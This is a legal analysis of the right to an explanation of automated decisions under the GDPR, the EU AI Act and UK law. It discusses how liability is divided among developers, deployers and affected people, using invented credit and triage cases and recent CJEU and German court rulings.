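# The right to an explanation of automated decisions and who bears liability: developers, deployers or the people affected

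## The people, the duties and the kinds of liability involved

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Banks use such software to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applications, and hospitals to set the order in which doctors see patients. Several laws, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its AI Act, give the person the decision is about (the "affected person") some right to learn how or why it was made. Whoever must supply that information has an "explanation duty".

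*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation narrowly, as a description, in terms a human can follow, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the result, or why two people whose cases look alike got different results. These questions can be answered without publishing the program.

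A right to an explanation gives the affected person information about a decision. If the decision was wrong and caused a loss, the explanation may help that person sue or help the company defend itself, but it may also make no difference to who pays.

### From developer to affected person

The developer (the "provider" in the AI Act and the "manufacturer" in product liability law) builds and supplies the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make decisions about people, such as a bank or hospital. A single company can be both. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents that takes its definitions from the AI Act, classifies an employer or public body that runs a system on other people as a deployer, as well as a platform that runs its own system.

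Often another company is also involved. For example, a credit scoring company collects records about people, turns them into a score and sells the score to banks, which may never see the records. The GDPR uses the term "controller" for whoever determines why and how personal data is processed. The controller is usually the deployer but sometimes the scoring company.

The software is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it and it cannot pay damages.

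Writers on AI law do not all use these terms in the same way. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) use "deployer" for a firm that adapts a developer's model to a narrower purpose, and "user" for the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or hospital. Their observations about what each party knows apply whichever terms are used. Developers know the limits of their models but do not know how customers will use them. The organisation using the system knows its own purposes best but may be unaware of weaknesses that arose earlier in the supply chain. Companies also withhold information for commercial reasons or fail to notice risks they have created, and some risks appear only when one firm's component is combined with another's. Reed and colleagues conclude that placing every regulatory obligation on one party would make it liable for things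 outside its knowledge and control.

That argument for protecting companies from one another applies more strongly to the affected person, who had no part in building or running the system and usually knows least about it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is also hard for anyone harmed to trace the harm to a specific design choice, partly because companies do not make full information about their risk management public.

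Companies in the chain can divide some of the liability among themselves by contract, using warranties, indemnities and caps on what each will pay. These contracts determine which company ultimately bears the cost, but the affected person is not normally a party to them, and whether that person receives anything is a separate question.

### Two cases

Two invented cases make the problem concrete.

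In Case A, Ana applies to a bank for a cheap loan. The bank has bought her credit score from a scoring company, and the score reflects another person's default. The bank's software refuses her because of that score. She borrows on worse terms and pays an extra 100 euros a month for 30 months, or 3,000 euros in all.

In Case B, a hospital uses triage software, which ranks patients by urgency. The software ranks one patient too low, and the resulting delay causes an injury that costs 40,000 euros.

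Ana has lost only money, and the error behind her loss is in a record that somebody could look up. The patient has suffered a bodily injury, and the error could lie in the model, in what the staff typed in, or in how the hospital set up the software.

### Explaining and paying

A company fulfils a duty to explain by giving the affected person information and meets a liability by paying compensation, and it can owe either without the other.

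Doshi-Velez and colleagues use American product liability as their example of liability that requires no explanation. Someone injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without any inquiry into why the manufacturer chose the design. It is also common to explain a decision without being liable for it. A bank that rejects an applicant who does earn too little, and tells her that is the reason, has explained its decision but owes her nothing for it. A judge who passes a criminal sentence must also give reasons, so that the defendant can detect and challenge an error.

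The two duties are connected in a lawsuit. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, in many civil cases the plaintiff first presents evidence that a decision was wrong, and the defendant must then give an innocent explanation or concede the error. This order suits disputes in which the plaintiff can see what went wrong, but it works poorly for Ana because the scoring company holds the evidence. If the explanation duty applied before any lawsuit, she could learn about the default while still deciding whether to complain. A company can also breach the explanation duty itself by staying silent or giving false reasons. The statute determines whether that breach alone entitles anyone to money.

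### The basic rules of liability

Outside contract, most claims for compensation belong to tort law, the part of private law that lets a person sue someone who has wronged them. An award of damages in principle shifts the victim's legally recognised losses to the defendant (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, 2003). Without an award, the victim bears them. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce restated this starting point for AI in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement about unintentional harms. According to a summary by the law firm Enyo Law, *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the statement's position is that the person who suffers a loss generally bears it unless somebody else was at fault or had given a contractual warranty. Strict liability for defective products is an exception.

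Fault in this setting usually means negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused foreseeable damage. Courts measure care by what a reasonable person would have done. In the leading case, discussed in a newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, a farmer's hayrick was at risk of catching fire. He tried to reduce the risk but made it worse, and the fire burned his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his honest best but still held him liable. A developer that tried hard is in the same position as the farmer if a reasonable developer would have done better.

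Under strict liability, people must pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. In the standard example, someone who injures a bystander while blasting with dynamite must pay however careful they were, whereas a driver must pay only for careless driving. Legal systems draw this line in different places, and the practical difference can be small. Many European countries make liability for road accidents strict, according to Oertel (2024) in *Strict Liability in the Principles of European Tort Law*. England has kept negligence for drivers, but its courts expect so much of them that hardly any excuse succeeds. For software, the most important strict rule is product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for damage from a defective product. The EU's new product liability directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability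 for defective products*.

Under either rule the claimant must prove causation, and the usual test is whether the loss would have happened "but for" what the defendant did. For an automated decision, this involves at least two links. Ana must show that the bank's software would have accepted her if the score had been right, and that she would then have taken the cheap loan and saved the 3,000 euros. An explanation that identifies the decisive factor is relevant mainly to the first link, which can be hard to prove without help because the path from input to output is often opaque and may be impossible to recover afterwards. Kingston's *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) notes a further difficulty when a system only recommends an action, because another agent must then have acted on the recommendation. English law relaxes the but-for test in limited circumstances. Where several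 parties each broke a duty of care and contributed to a single harm, it can be enough that one of them contributed materially. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce saw no reason in principle to exclude AI from that approach.

The burden of proof determines which party loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The claimant normally bears it and must show that each element of the claim is more probable than not. When only the defendant can inspect the software, that rule may be enough to decide the case. Some legal texts allow a court to reverse the burden. The Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules by a group of European scholars, would let a court require the defendant to disprove fault if the danger is grave enough.

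Contributory fault is carelessness by the injured person that helped cause the damage. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the American versions with a loss of 100,000 dollars for which the victim bears one per cent of the fault. Comparative negligence subtracts the victim's share, so the victim recovers 99,000 dollars. Under contributory negligence the victim recovers nothing, because that one per cent bars the whole claim. A defendant might argue contributory fault against someone who received an explanation and ignored it.

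Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. Common-law courts are reluctant to award damages for it in negligence. In the textbook example, a careless defendant damages the only bridge to an island. The island's shops lose customers but cannot recover their lost trade unless they own the bridge. Scholars disagree about why. The judge and economist Richard Posner argued that the customers spend their money elsewhere, so the economy as a whole loses nothing. Kantian theorists answer that the shops had no right in the bridge that anyone could violate. Under this distinction, Ana's loss of 3,000 euros is purely economic, while the patient's loss of 40,000 euros results from an injury.

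### What can shift, and from where

People who say that an explanation shifts responsibility may mean legal liability, which is the legal obligation to pay. They may also mean effort or blame, which can shift without changing who is legally liable.

Effort is the time and money it takes to put a decision right. Once the bank has told Ana that her score was the reason, somebody has to find the wrong record, write to the scoring company, chase the reply and apply again. If Ana has to do this, she bears the effort even though no court would hold her liable. The effort also affects whether she ever gets compensation. Tort law lets victims seek compensation but doesn't guarantee it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* reports that most victims put up with the loss and move on. For a claim of 3,000 euros, a lawyer's bill could easily make that the sensible choice.

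Blame is a matter of opinion and can shift without any change in the facts. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI. At first, 36 per cent of them assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again among the victim, the deployer and the person using the AI. The system's share often went to the victim or the user, in between 27 and 73 per cent of the relevant answers depending on how the shift is calculated. The experiment did not test explanations, but it shows that jurors can shift blame to a victim without learning anything new about that person. In an American trial, the jury's division of fault directly affects what the victim receives.

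The sensible baseline for any claim about a shift in liability is the same law and the same facts without the explanation duty. If Ana would have recovered her 3,000 euros anyway, the duty has shifted no legal liability. If she would have failed for lack of proof and the explanation supplies it, the duty has shifted a loss of 3,000 euros from her to a defendant. If she would have recovered everything, but a court now deducts a fifth because she ignored a clear notice, 600 euros of the loss have shifted back to her. Without this baseline, it is easy to attribute liability to the right to an explanation when negligence or product liability law had already imposed it. The baseline matters for effort as well, because without an explanation Ana might have searched for the error far longer or never known that there was one.

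The deployer may also have to pay, even if it was not careless. Some duties in English law, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, are non-delegable, which means that whoever owes them remains responsible when someone or something else does the work. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce thought that a party with such a duty is likely to be liable when an AI causes the harm that the party had to prevent. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of the American rule of joint and several liability in which even a defendant with one per cent of the fault may have to pay the victim the whole 99,000 dollars.

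Ana may also receive no compensation, either because the court finds no one careless or because she gives up after her second letter. She then loses 3,000 euros, just as she would if a court had rejected her claim because of her own carelessness, but nobody has found her at fault.

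## What the right to an explanation requires, and who must give it

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes mainly from the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. The phrase does not appear in the GDPR's binding articles, and lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, held that it does exist. The controller must give the explanation, and a developer that only built and sold the software is rarely the controller.

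### The GDPR provisions

Under Article 22, a decision counts only if software alone made it and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, a paragraph in the GDPR's preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A website's automated choice of which advert to show would not normally qualify.

Under Article 22(2), an organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to provide safeguards. At a minimum, the person must be able to have a human at the organisation intervene, put their side of the case and contest the decision. If the organisation relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Under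 Article 22(4), these decisions may use sensitive data, such as health data, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and again with safeguards.

Three other articles set out the duty to inform. Article 13(2)(f) applies when an organisation collects data from the person, Article 14(2)(g) when it gets the data from somewhere else, and Article 15(1)(h) when the person asks. All three require the controller to disclose that it makes automated decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and expected consequences for the person. A controller normally has one month to answer a request under Article 15, and the answer is free unless the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

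Recital 71 goes further than any of these articles. Its list of safeguards closely follows Article 22(3) but adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Much of the legal dispute was about how to treat that addition.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi made the best-known case against the right in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision. A lender can describe its scoring system before anyone applies, for example by listing the types of data it considers. It can tell an applicant which of her data counted, and how heavily, only after it has scored her. In their view, the GDPR guaranteed only the general description, under what they called a "right to be informed".

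Wachter and colleagues mainly argued that Recital 71 could not establish a right to an explanation, because recitals help courts interpret an unclear article but cannot create a rule on their own, as the CJEU had held in 1989. They also thought lawmakers had deliberately left the right out of Article 22. The European Parliament had proposed putting it in the binding text, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) had suggested moving it to a recital, and the final version followed the Council. They argued that the notices under Articles 13 and 14 could not provide the right either, because an organisation sends them when it obtains the data, usually before there is any decision to explain. They read the right of access in Article 15 as similarly limited. They added that it would be unfair to fine companies for breaching a duty that was never clearly set out in law.

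Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), answered that the debate had neglected the words of Articles 13 to 15. They argued that information about the logic of a decision is an explanation, whatever one calls it, and that it has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who is presumably not a technical expert. As a practical test, they proposed that the information should at least let her use her other rights, for instance by helping her understand the decision well enough to tell whether she has a discrimination claim. They did not want the law to prescribe a fixed format, such as a list of the main factors, because some complex models might be easier to explain in another way. But they accepted that if a technology could not provide what the law required, nobody could lawfully use it for these decisions.

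The drafting history is good evidence that the legislators did not want an express right to an explanation in Article 22, but weaker evidence about Article 15, whose wording still had to mean something. Wachter and colleagues themselves accepted that later case law might read a right to an explanation into the required safeguards.

They also warned that any such right would cover few decisions, because even trivial human involvement might take a decision outside Article 22. Selbst and Powles doubted this reading, which would leave the provisions with almost no purpose. They cited draft guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, under which a token human check is not enough and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

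### What the Court decided in 2025

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment settled the main question. A mobile operator had refused a woman known as CK a phone contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her more than it already had.

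The company had told CK very little. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it showed her indicated very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had breached Article 15(1)(h). The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so because it considered the information CK already had sufficient. CK challenged this too, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that would have earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

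The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required. The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives the affected person a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. The controller must explain concisely and intelligibly the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, even if the processing is complex. The person must be able to understand which of their data the software used, and the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must also be able to understand how the software used that data.

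Disclosing the algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient to explain a decision. The Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be a concise and intelligible explanation. For a credit profile, it suggested that the controller could tell the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "with two more years at your current address, you would have passed".

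On the central question, the Court's ruling is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. It used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15, so it did not have to treat the recital as a rule in its own right. But the ruling covers only decisions within Article 22, so the warning by Wachter and colleagues about narrow scope still applies.

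The judgment is less helpful on how CK could check that an explanation was true. The Vienna court had worried that the right would be useless if a company could give false information, and the CJEU answered part of this concern. CK can check her underlying data through the general right of access at the start of Article 15(1), and Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the favourable result it showed her differed from the one that led to the refusal. The words "actually applied" also rule out an invented account. But the Court did not endorse the expert's list of comparison scores, and without something like it an individual will rarely be able to detect a plausible but false explanation. A data protection authority is better placed to do so, because it can demand all the information it needs from the controller.

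A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access when it would endanger a business secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. That law protected third parties' secrets as well as the controller's, so the ruling also matters to a bank whose software supplier wants to keep its methods confidential.

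The CJEU interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. It ruled more than five years after the Austrian decision that CK was trying to enforce.

### When one company produces the score and another uses it

In CK's case the mobile operator refused the contract, but the scoring company had to give the explanation. An earlier CJEU judgment, *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* from December 2023, is the basis for this.

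After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, to give her the data it held about her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. If that had been right, Article 22 would have applied only to the lender.

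The Court disagreed. It held that producing a score about someone's ability to pay is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. The national court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency, and the lender generally would not have the information to give her one. It clarified that Article 22 is a prohibition with exceptions and applies whether or not the person objects.

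A scoring company's duty therefore depends partly on how its customers use the score. If one bank refuses everybody below a certain score and another treats the same score as a minor factor, the company makes an automated decision about the first bank's applicants but perhaps not about the second's. The Court did not say how heavily a customer must rely on the score.

The judgment also does not cover every developer. SCHUFA held data about identifiable people and calculated a score for each of them. If a company licenses scoring software to a bank, and the bank runs it on its own computers with its own data, the company does not produce any scores itself.

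### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR does not, because it can apply even when a human makes the final choice. The deployer must have based the decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

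Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes software for sorting job applicants, assessing the creditworthiness of individuals and triaging emergency patients. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR still mainly governs fully automated refusals of credit. Article 86 will mainly apply where an employee makes the decision with the software's help.

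The Act imposes a different duty on developers. Article 13 requires them to supply a high-risk system with instructions that let the deployer interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and any technical ability it has to provide information that helps explain its output. The system must also keep automatic logs, and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The instructions and logs should help a deployer write an explanation. But the developer owes the instructions to the deployer, and the affected person has no right under Article 13 to ask for them.

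These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the AI omnibus entered into force, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. It postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

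It is less clear whether the postponement covers Article 86. The article is in the remedies section of the Act's chapter on market surveillance, outside the chapter on high-risk systems, and originally had the general start date of August 2026, so on a literal reading it could already apply. The postponement probably does cover it, because the article concerns only high-risk systems and a system can hardly count as high-risk before the rules that classify it apply. A claimant should not rely on Article 86 before December 2027, though a cautious deployer might prepare explanations sooner.

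In practice, the omnibus delays the right on either reading. Until the high-risk rules apply, the developer has no duty under Article 13 to give the deployer the information needed for a good explanation. The wait may be longer for systems already on the market, because Article 111(2) contains a grace period for them, which Cuatrecasas says the omnibus clarified. These systems generally stay outside the high-risk regime until their design changes significantly.

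### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission presented a separate proposal to change the GDPR itself, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. It would have rewritten Article 22 to state when automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

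The Council did not accept the new structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop it. The Council of the EU's later draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It appears to keep a narrower change, under which an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier for a bank to rely on the contract exception, but it should not reduce the bank's duty to explain, because the decision would still fall within Article 22.

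The proposed changes to access requests may matter more to someone considering a lawsuit. According to EDRi, the Commission's version would let a controller refuse, delay or charge for a request that was not exclusively about data protection. A person who wants to correct a record and also find out whether she can sue might fail that test. The Council's May draft focuses on abusive intent, which the controller would have to demonstrate. Its examples include a person who makes a request hoping it will be refused, so that she can claim compensation. This test is narrower, but a defendant could still argue that a request is abusive before answering it.

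None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026), which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the institutions adopt a final text, Article 22 and the right of access apply in their existing form.

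### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no human had meaningful involvement in it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on significant decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. For other data, a company no longer needs one of the three exceptions. It can use any of the ordinary legal grounds for processing personal data, except the new ground of recognised legitimate interests, as long as it provides the safeguards in Article 22C.

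The UK's safeguards require the controller to tell people about significant automated decisions concerning them, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The safeguards don't include the word "explanation", but people also still have the right to request meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 22D lets the government make further regulations, including on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

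Neither of the CJEU's scoring judgments binds British courts, because both came after new CJEU rulings had stopped being binding there. A British court may still take them into account, and the UK provisions on access still resemble the EU's, so it would probably give some weight to the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It is less certain that a British scoring company would have to explain itself as SCHUFA did.

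### The gap between the duty and the evidence

All these laws place the duty to explain on whoever makes or uses the decision. California's privacy rules likewise address the business that uses the technology. A practical reason is that the affected person knows which bank or hospital they dealt with but may never have heard of its software supplier. A developer that only sells software usually owes that person no explanation. Recital 78 of the GDPR says only that producers should be encouraged to take data protection into account when designing their products.

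If the developer runs the software for its customer, it is normally a "processor", which means that it handles personal data on the controller's instructions. Their contract must require the developer to help the controller answer requests from affected people, as far as possible. If the developer uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and takes on a controller's duties.

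A deployer may have to explain a system it does not fully understand. The supplier knows how the model was trained, how it performed in tests and where it tends to fail, but may not share this. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a deployer such as a bank cannot excuse a poor explanation by pointing to the complexity of the software, so it needs a contract that obliges the supplier to help. Without one, the bank risks a fine or a claim for damages under the GDPR for failing to give an explanation that only the supplier could have provided.

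In Case A, Ana is in a fairly good position under EU law. The bank's software refused her automatically, so she can ask the bank to explain the refusal and have a person review it. The bank can tell her that her score was below its limit. Because the bank drew strongly on the score, she can also ask the scoring company how it calculated it. A useful answer would be that she would have passed without the default on her record.

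She may most need the copy of her data, though, because it would show that the default belongs to someone else. She has a right to that copy even if the decision was not fully automated. The scoring company must also give her any information it has about where the entry came from, and must correct the entry. These answers could help her considerably in proving the first link in her claim, that a correct score would have got her the loan. They would not necessarily show whether carelessness caused the mix-up, since the company has to explain how it used her data but does not have to show her its internal quality checks.

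Her position would be weaker if a loan officer had weighed the score against her payslips and made a real decision. In that case, neither the refusal nor the score may count as an automated decision under the GDPR. She would still get the copy of her data, but she would probably have to wait until Article 86 of the AI Act applies to get an explanation from the bank.

The patient in Case B faces more obstacles. If the triage software set the order of treatment by itself, Article 22 probably applies, because a place in the queue can seriously affect someone's health. The hospital would then need explicit consent or a suitable law to use health data, and a patient in an emergency would struggle to give considered consent. If a nurse reviewed each ranking and could change it, the decision was not solely automated. The patient could argue that the nurse nearly always followed the software, as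 lenders followed SCHUFA's scores. But the SCHUFA case involved two separate companies, and it is unclear whether the same reasoning applies within one hospital.

Article 86 should eventually help with such mixed decisions, because Annex III includes emergency triage. It would not help if the software is high-risk only because it is a medical device, since that category has its own rules and a later start date of August 2028.

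If the hospital does explain the ranking, it can show the patient which symptoms and measurements staff entered and which of them lowered the priority. If someone typed in the wrong heart rate, the explanation may reveal the error. If the entries were correct and the ranking was still too low, the fault could be in the model or in how the hospital configured it. Finding out which may require the developer's test results, its records of similar errors and the history of changes to the software. The patient has no right under the GDPR or the AI Act to demand these from the developer, and would have to get them through the hospital or by court order.

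## Compensation and fines under data protection law

When a company breaks the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, the people it harmed can sue it for compensation under Article 82, and a data protection authority can also fine it. The fine goes to the state, even when a complaint from one of those people started the investigation.

### What a claimant has to prove

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage because of a breach of the regulation is entitled to compensation from the controller or, in narrower circumstances, from a processor. The claimant must prove the breach, the damage and a causal link between them. LG Bamberg, a German regional court (Landgericht), applied these requirements to a claim against the credit agency SCHUFA in *Immaterieller Schadensersatzanspruch infolge der Mitteilung eines automatisiert berechneten Bonitätsscores* (2025).

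The claimant can rely on a breach of any duty in the GDPR. For automated decisions, the most relevant are the restrictions in Article 22, the duty to explain in Article 15 and the duty in Article 5 to keep personal data accurate. But a breach alone does not entitle the claimant to compensation. If a bank's software unlawfully decides a loan application but grants the loan on the best terms available, the applicant will probably have no damage to claim for.

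Damage can be material or non-material. Material damage includes pure economic loss, so Ana avoids the obstacle she would face in a common-law negligence claim. Non-material damage includes distress and loss of control over one's data. Following Germany's Federal Court of Justice, LG Bamberg accepted that a brief loss of control can be enough, even without further noticeable consequences. The CJEU held in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026) that the claimant must still show that she actually suffered such damage.

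The award may only compensate for the harm. According to LG Bamberg, a court may not increase it to punish or deter the controller, and must ignore how serious the breach was and how often the controller repeated it against the same person. If the harm is the same, a bank that knowingly broke the law therefore owes no more than one that made an honest mistake.

Even after the claimant has proved all this, Article 82(3) lets a controller avoid liability if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. This defence places Article 82 between ordinary negligence and strict liability, since Ana does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but the controller can still avoid paying. A controller will struggle to use the defence by blaming its own software. A commentary published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that "the algorithm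 did it" is no excuse because controllers must be able to justify the rules their algorithms apply.

A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions.

If several companies took part in the same processing and each is responsible for the damage, each is liable to the claimant for the full amount. A company that pays the full amount can recover the others' shares from them. Suppose a court finds a scoring company 80 per cent and a bank 20 per cent responsible for a loss of 3,000 euros. The claimant can collect all 3,000 euros from the bank, which can recover 2,400 euros from the scoring company. If the scoring company is insolvent, the bank bears that loss.

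### Claims that the automated decision was unlawful

German lawsuits over SCHUFA's scores have had conflicting results. In a Bamberg case, the claimant said he had repaid loans on time for almost 30 years, but that banks had refused him since 2022. SCHUFA's report showed no payment problems, yet gave him a basic score of 9.91 on a scale from 0 to 100.

LG Bamberg held in March 2025 that SCHUFA's scoring broke Article 22, because banks relied heavily on the scores and none of the exceptions applied. SCHUFA could not use the contract exception because its contracts were with the banks. The claimant asked for at least 5,000 euros, and the court awarded him 1,000 for losing control of his data when SCHUFA sent the scores to banks. The court considered this worse than a leak of details that someone had posted on a social network, because SCHUFA had calculated the scores itself and they affected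 his access to credit. The award did not cover any financial loss from the refused loans. The court's published record lists an appeal but no decision on it.

A month later, in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth awarded 3,000 euros to a woman whom several banks had refused small consumer loans. She told the court that she felt like an outcast. The court compensated her for feeling powerless because she did not know which of her data counted against her or what to do about it. It awarded nothing for financial loss, because the banks might have refused her even if SCHUFA had followed the law.

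The Bayreuth figure is open to doubt. The court based it partly on the large number of breaches, which LG Bamberg said a court must ignore. Repeated breaches could legitimately justify a higher award if they made the woman's distress worse, but the Bayreuth court did not give that reason. In another case, the Bremen Regional Court awarded 1,000 euros to a man who could not rent a home or get insurance because of his score, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*.

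The courts disagree most about how a claimant can prove that the score was decisive. LG Bayreuth presumed that it was, because banks would hardly pay for scores they did not use. It added that in mass consumer business it would be very unusual for someone to review a refusal individually after a bad score. SCHUFA could have rebutted the presumption but offered no evidence of how its customers decided.

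LG Würzburg's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisierte Scorewertbildung ohne Außenwirkung* (2025) put the burden of proof on the claimant. He blamed his score for the loss of a phone contract, an order of medicine and a flat. His screenshots from two of the companies showed no reason for the refusals, and he admitted that he had told the landlord he was out of work. The court dismissed the whole claim and ordered him to pay the costs.

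In January 2026, the higher regional court (Oberlandesgericht, or OLG) in Bamberg announced that it intended to dismiss his appeal because the appeal plainly had no prospect of success. According to the headnotes to this notice, *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (OLG Bamberg, 2026), creating a score or passing it on does not trigger Article 22 if someone else then makes their own decision. OLG München (2025) had also required claimants to show that a specific decision about them rested mainly on the score. The appeal against the 1,000-euro award in Bamberg is before another panel of the same higher court, so that award may not be upheld.

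The Würzburg claimant would probably have struggled to claim for the flat under either approach, because he had himself supplied another good reason for the refusal. The difference matters more to someone with a clean application and a refusal letter that gives no reason. The Bayreuth presumption is fairer in that case, because a credit agency can ask the banks it has contracts with how they use its scores, while a rejected applicant has little chance of finding out.

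German lawmakers have also worked on a new provision, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, to settle when scoring is lawful. Bitkom (2026), an association of digital companies, supported the aim but argued that the February 2026 draft would not achieve it. A national law that authorised scoring and contained suitable safeguards could end many claims based on Article 22, but companies would still have to explain scores and keep the underlying data accurate.

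### Claims that the explanation came late or not at all

Ignoring a request for information can lead to compensation under the CJEU's ruling in *Brillen Rottler*, even though Article 82(2) refers to damage caused by "processing". In that case, someone subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and asked for access to their data 13 days later, according to Mondaq's *CJEU rules on GDPR access rights and abuse of rights*. The optician refused, calling the request abusive, and the subscriber claimed at least 1,000 euros.

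The CJEU held that Article 82 covers damage resulting from a breach of the right of access in Article 15(1). The right to an explanation is part of Article 15(1), so the ruling should also apply to a company that wrongly refuses to explain a decision. Uncertainty about whether the company has processed the claimant's data can count as damage, provided that she actually suffered it and her own conduct was not its determining cause.

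The Court also let controllers refuse even a first request if they can prove an abusive intention, such as creating the conditions for a compensation claim. A controller may cite public information that the person has made many requests and then claimed compensation. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU First Request for Access May Be Rejected as Abusive Under GDPR* calls this practice "GDPR hopping". Ana's request would look very different, because she wants to know why a bank turned her down.

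Her financial loss from a late explanation would usually be small. Suppose the scoring company has one month to answer her and takes five. If an answer on time would have let her correct the record and switch to the cheaper loan four months earlier, the delay cost her four extra payments of 100 euros, or 400 euros. The false default caused the full loss of 3,000 euros, which already includes those 400, so she cannot add the two sums.

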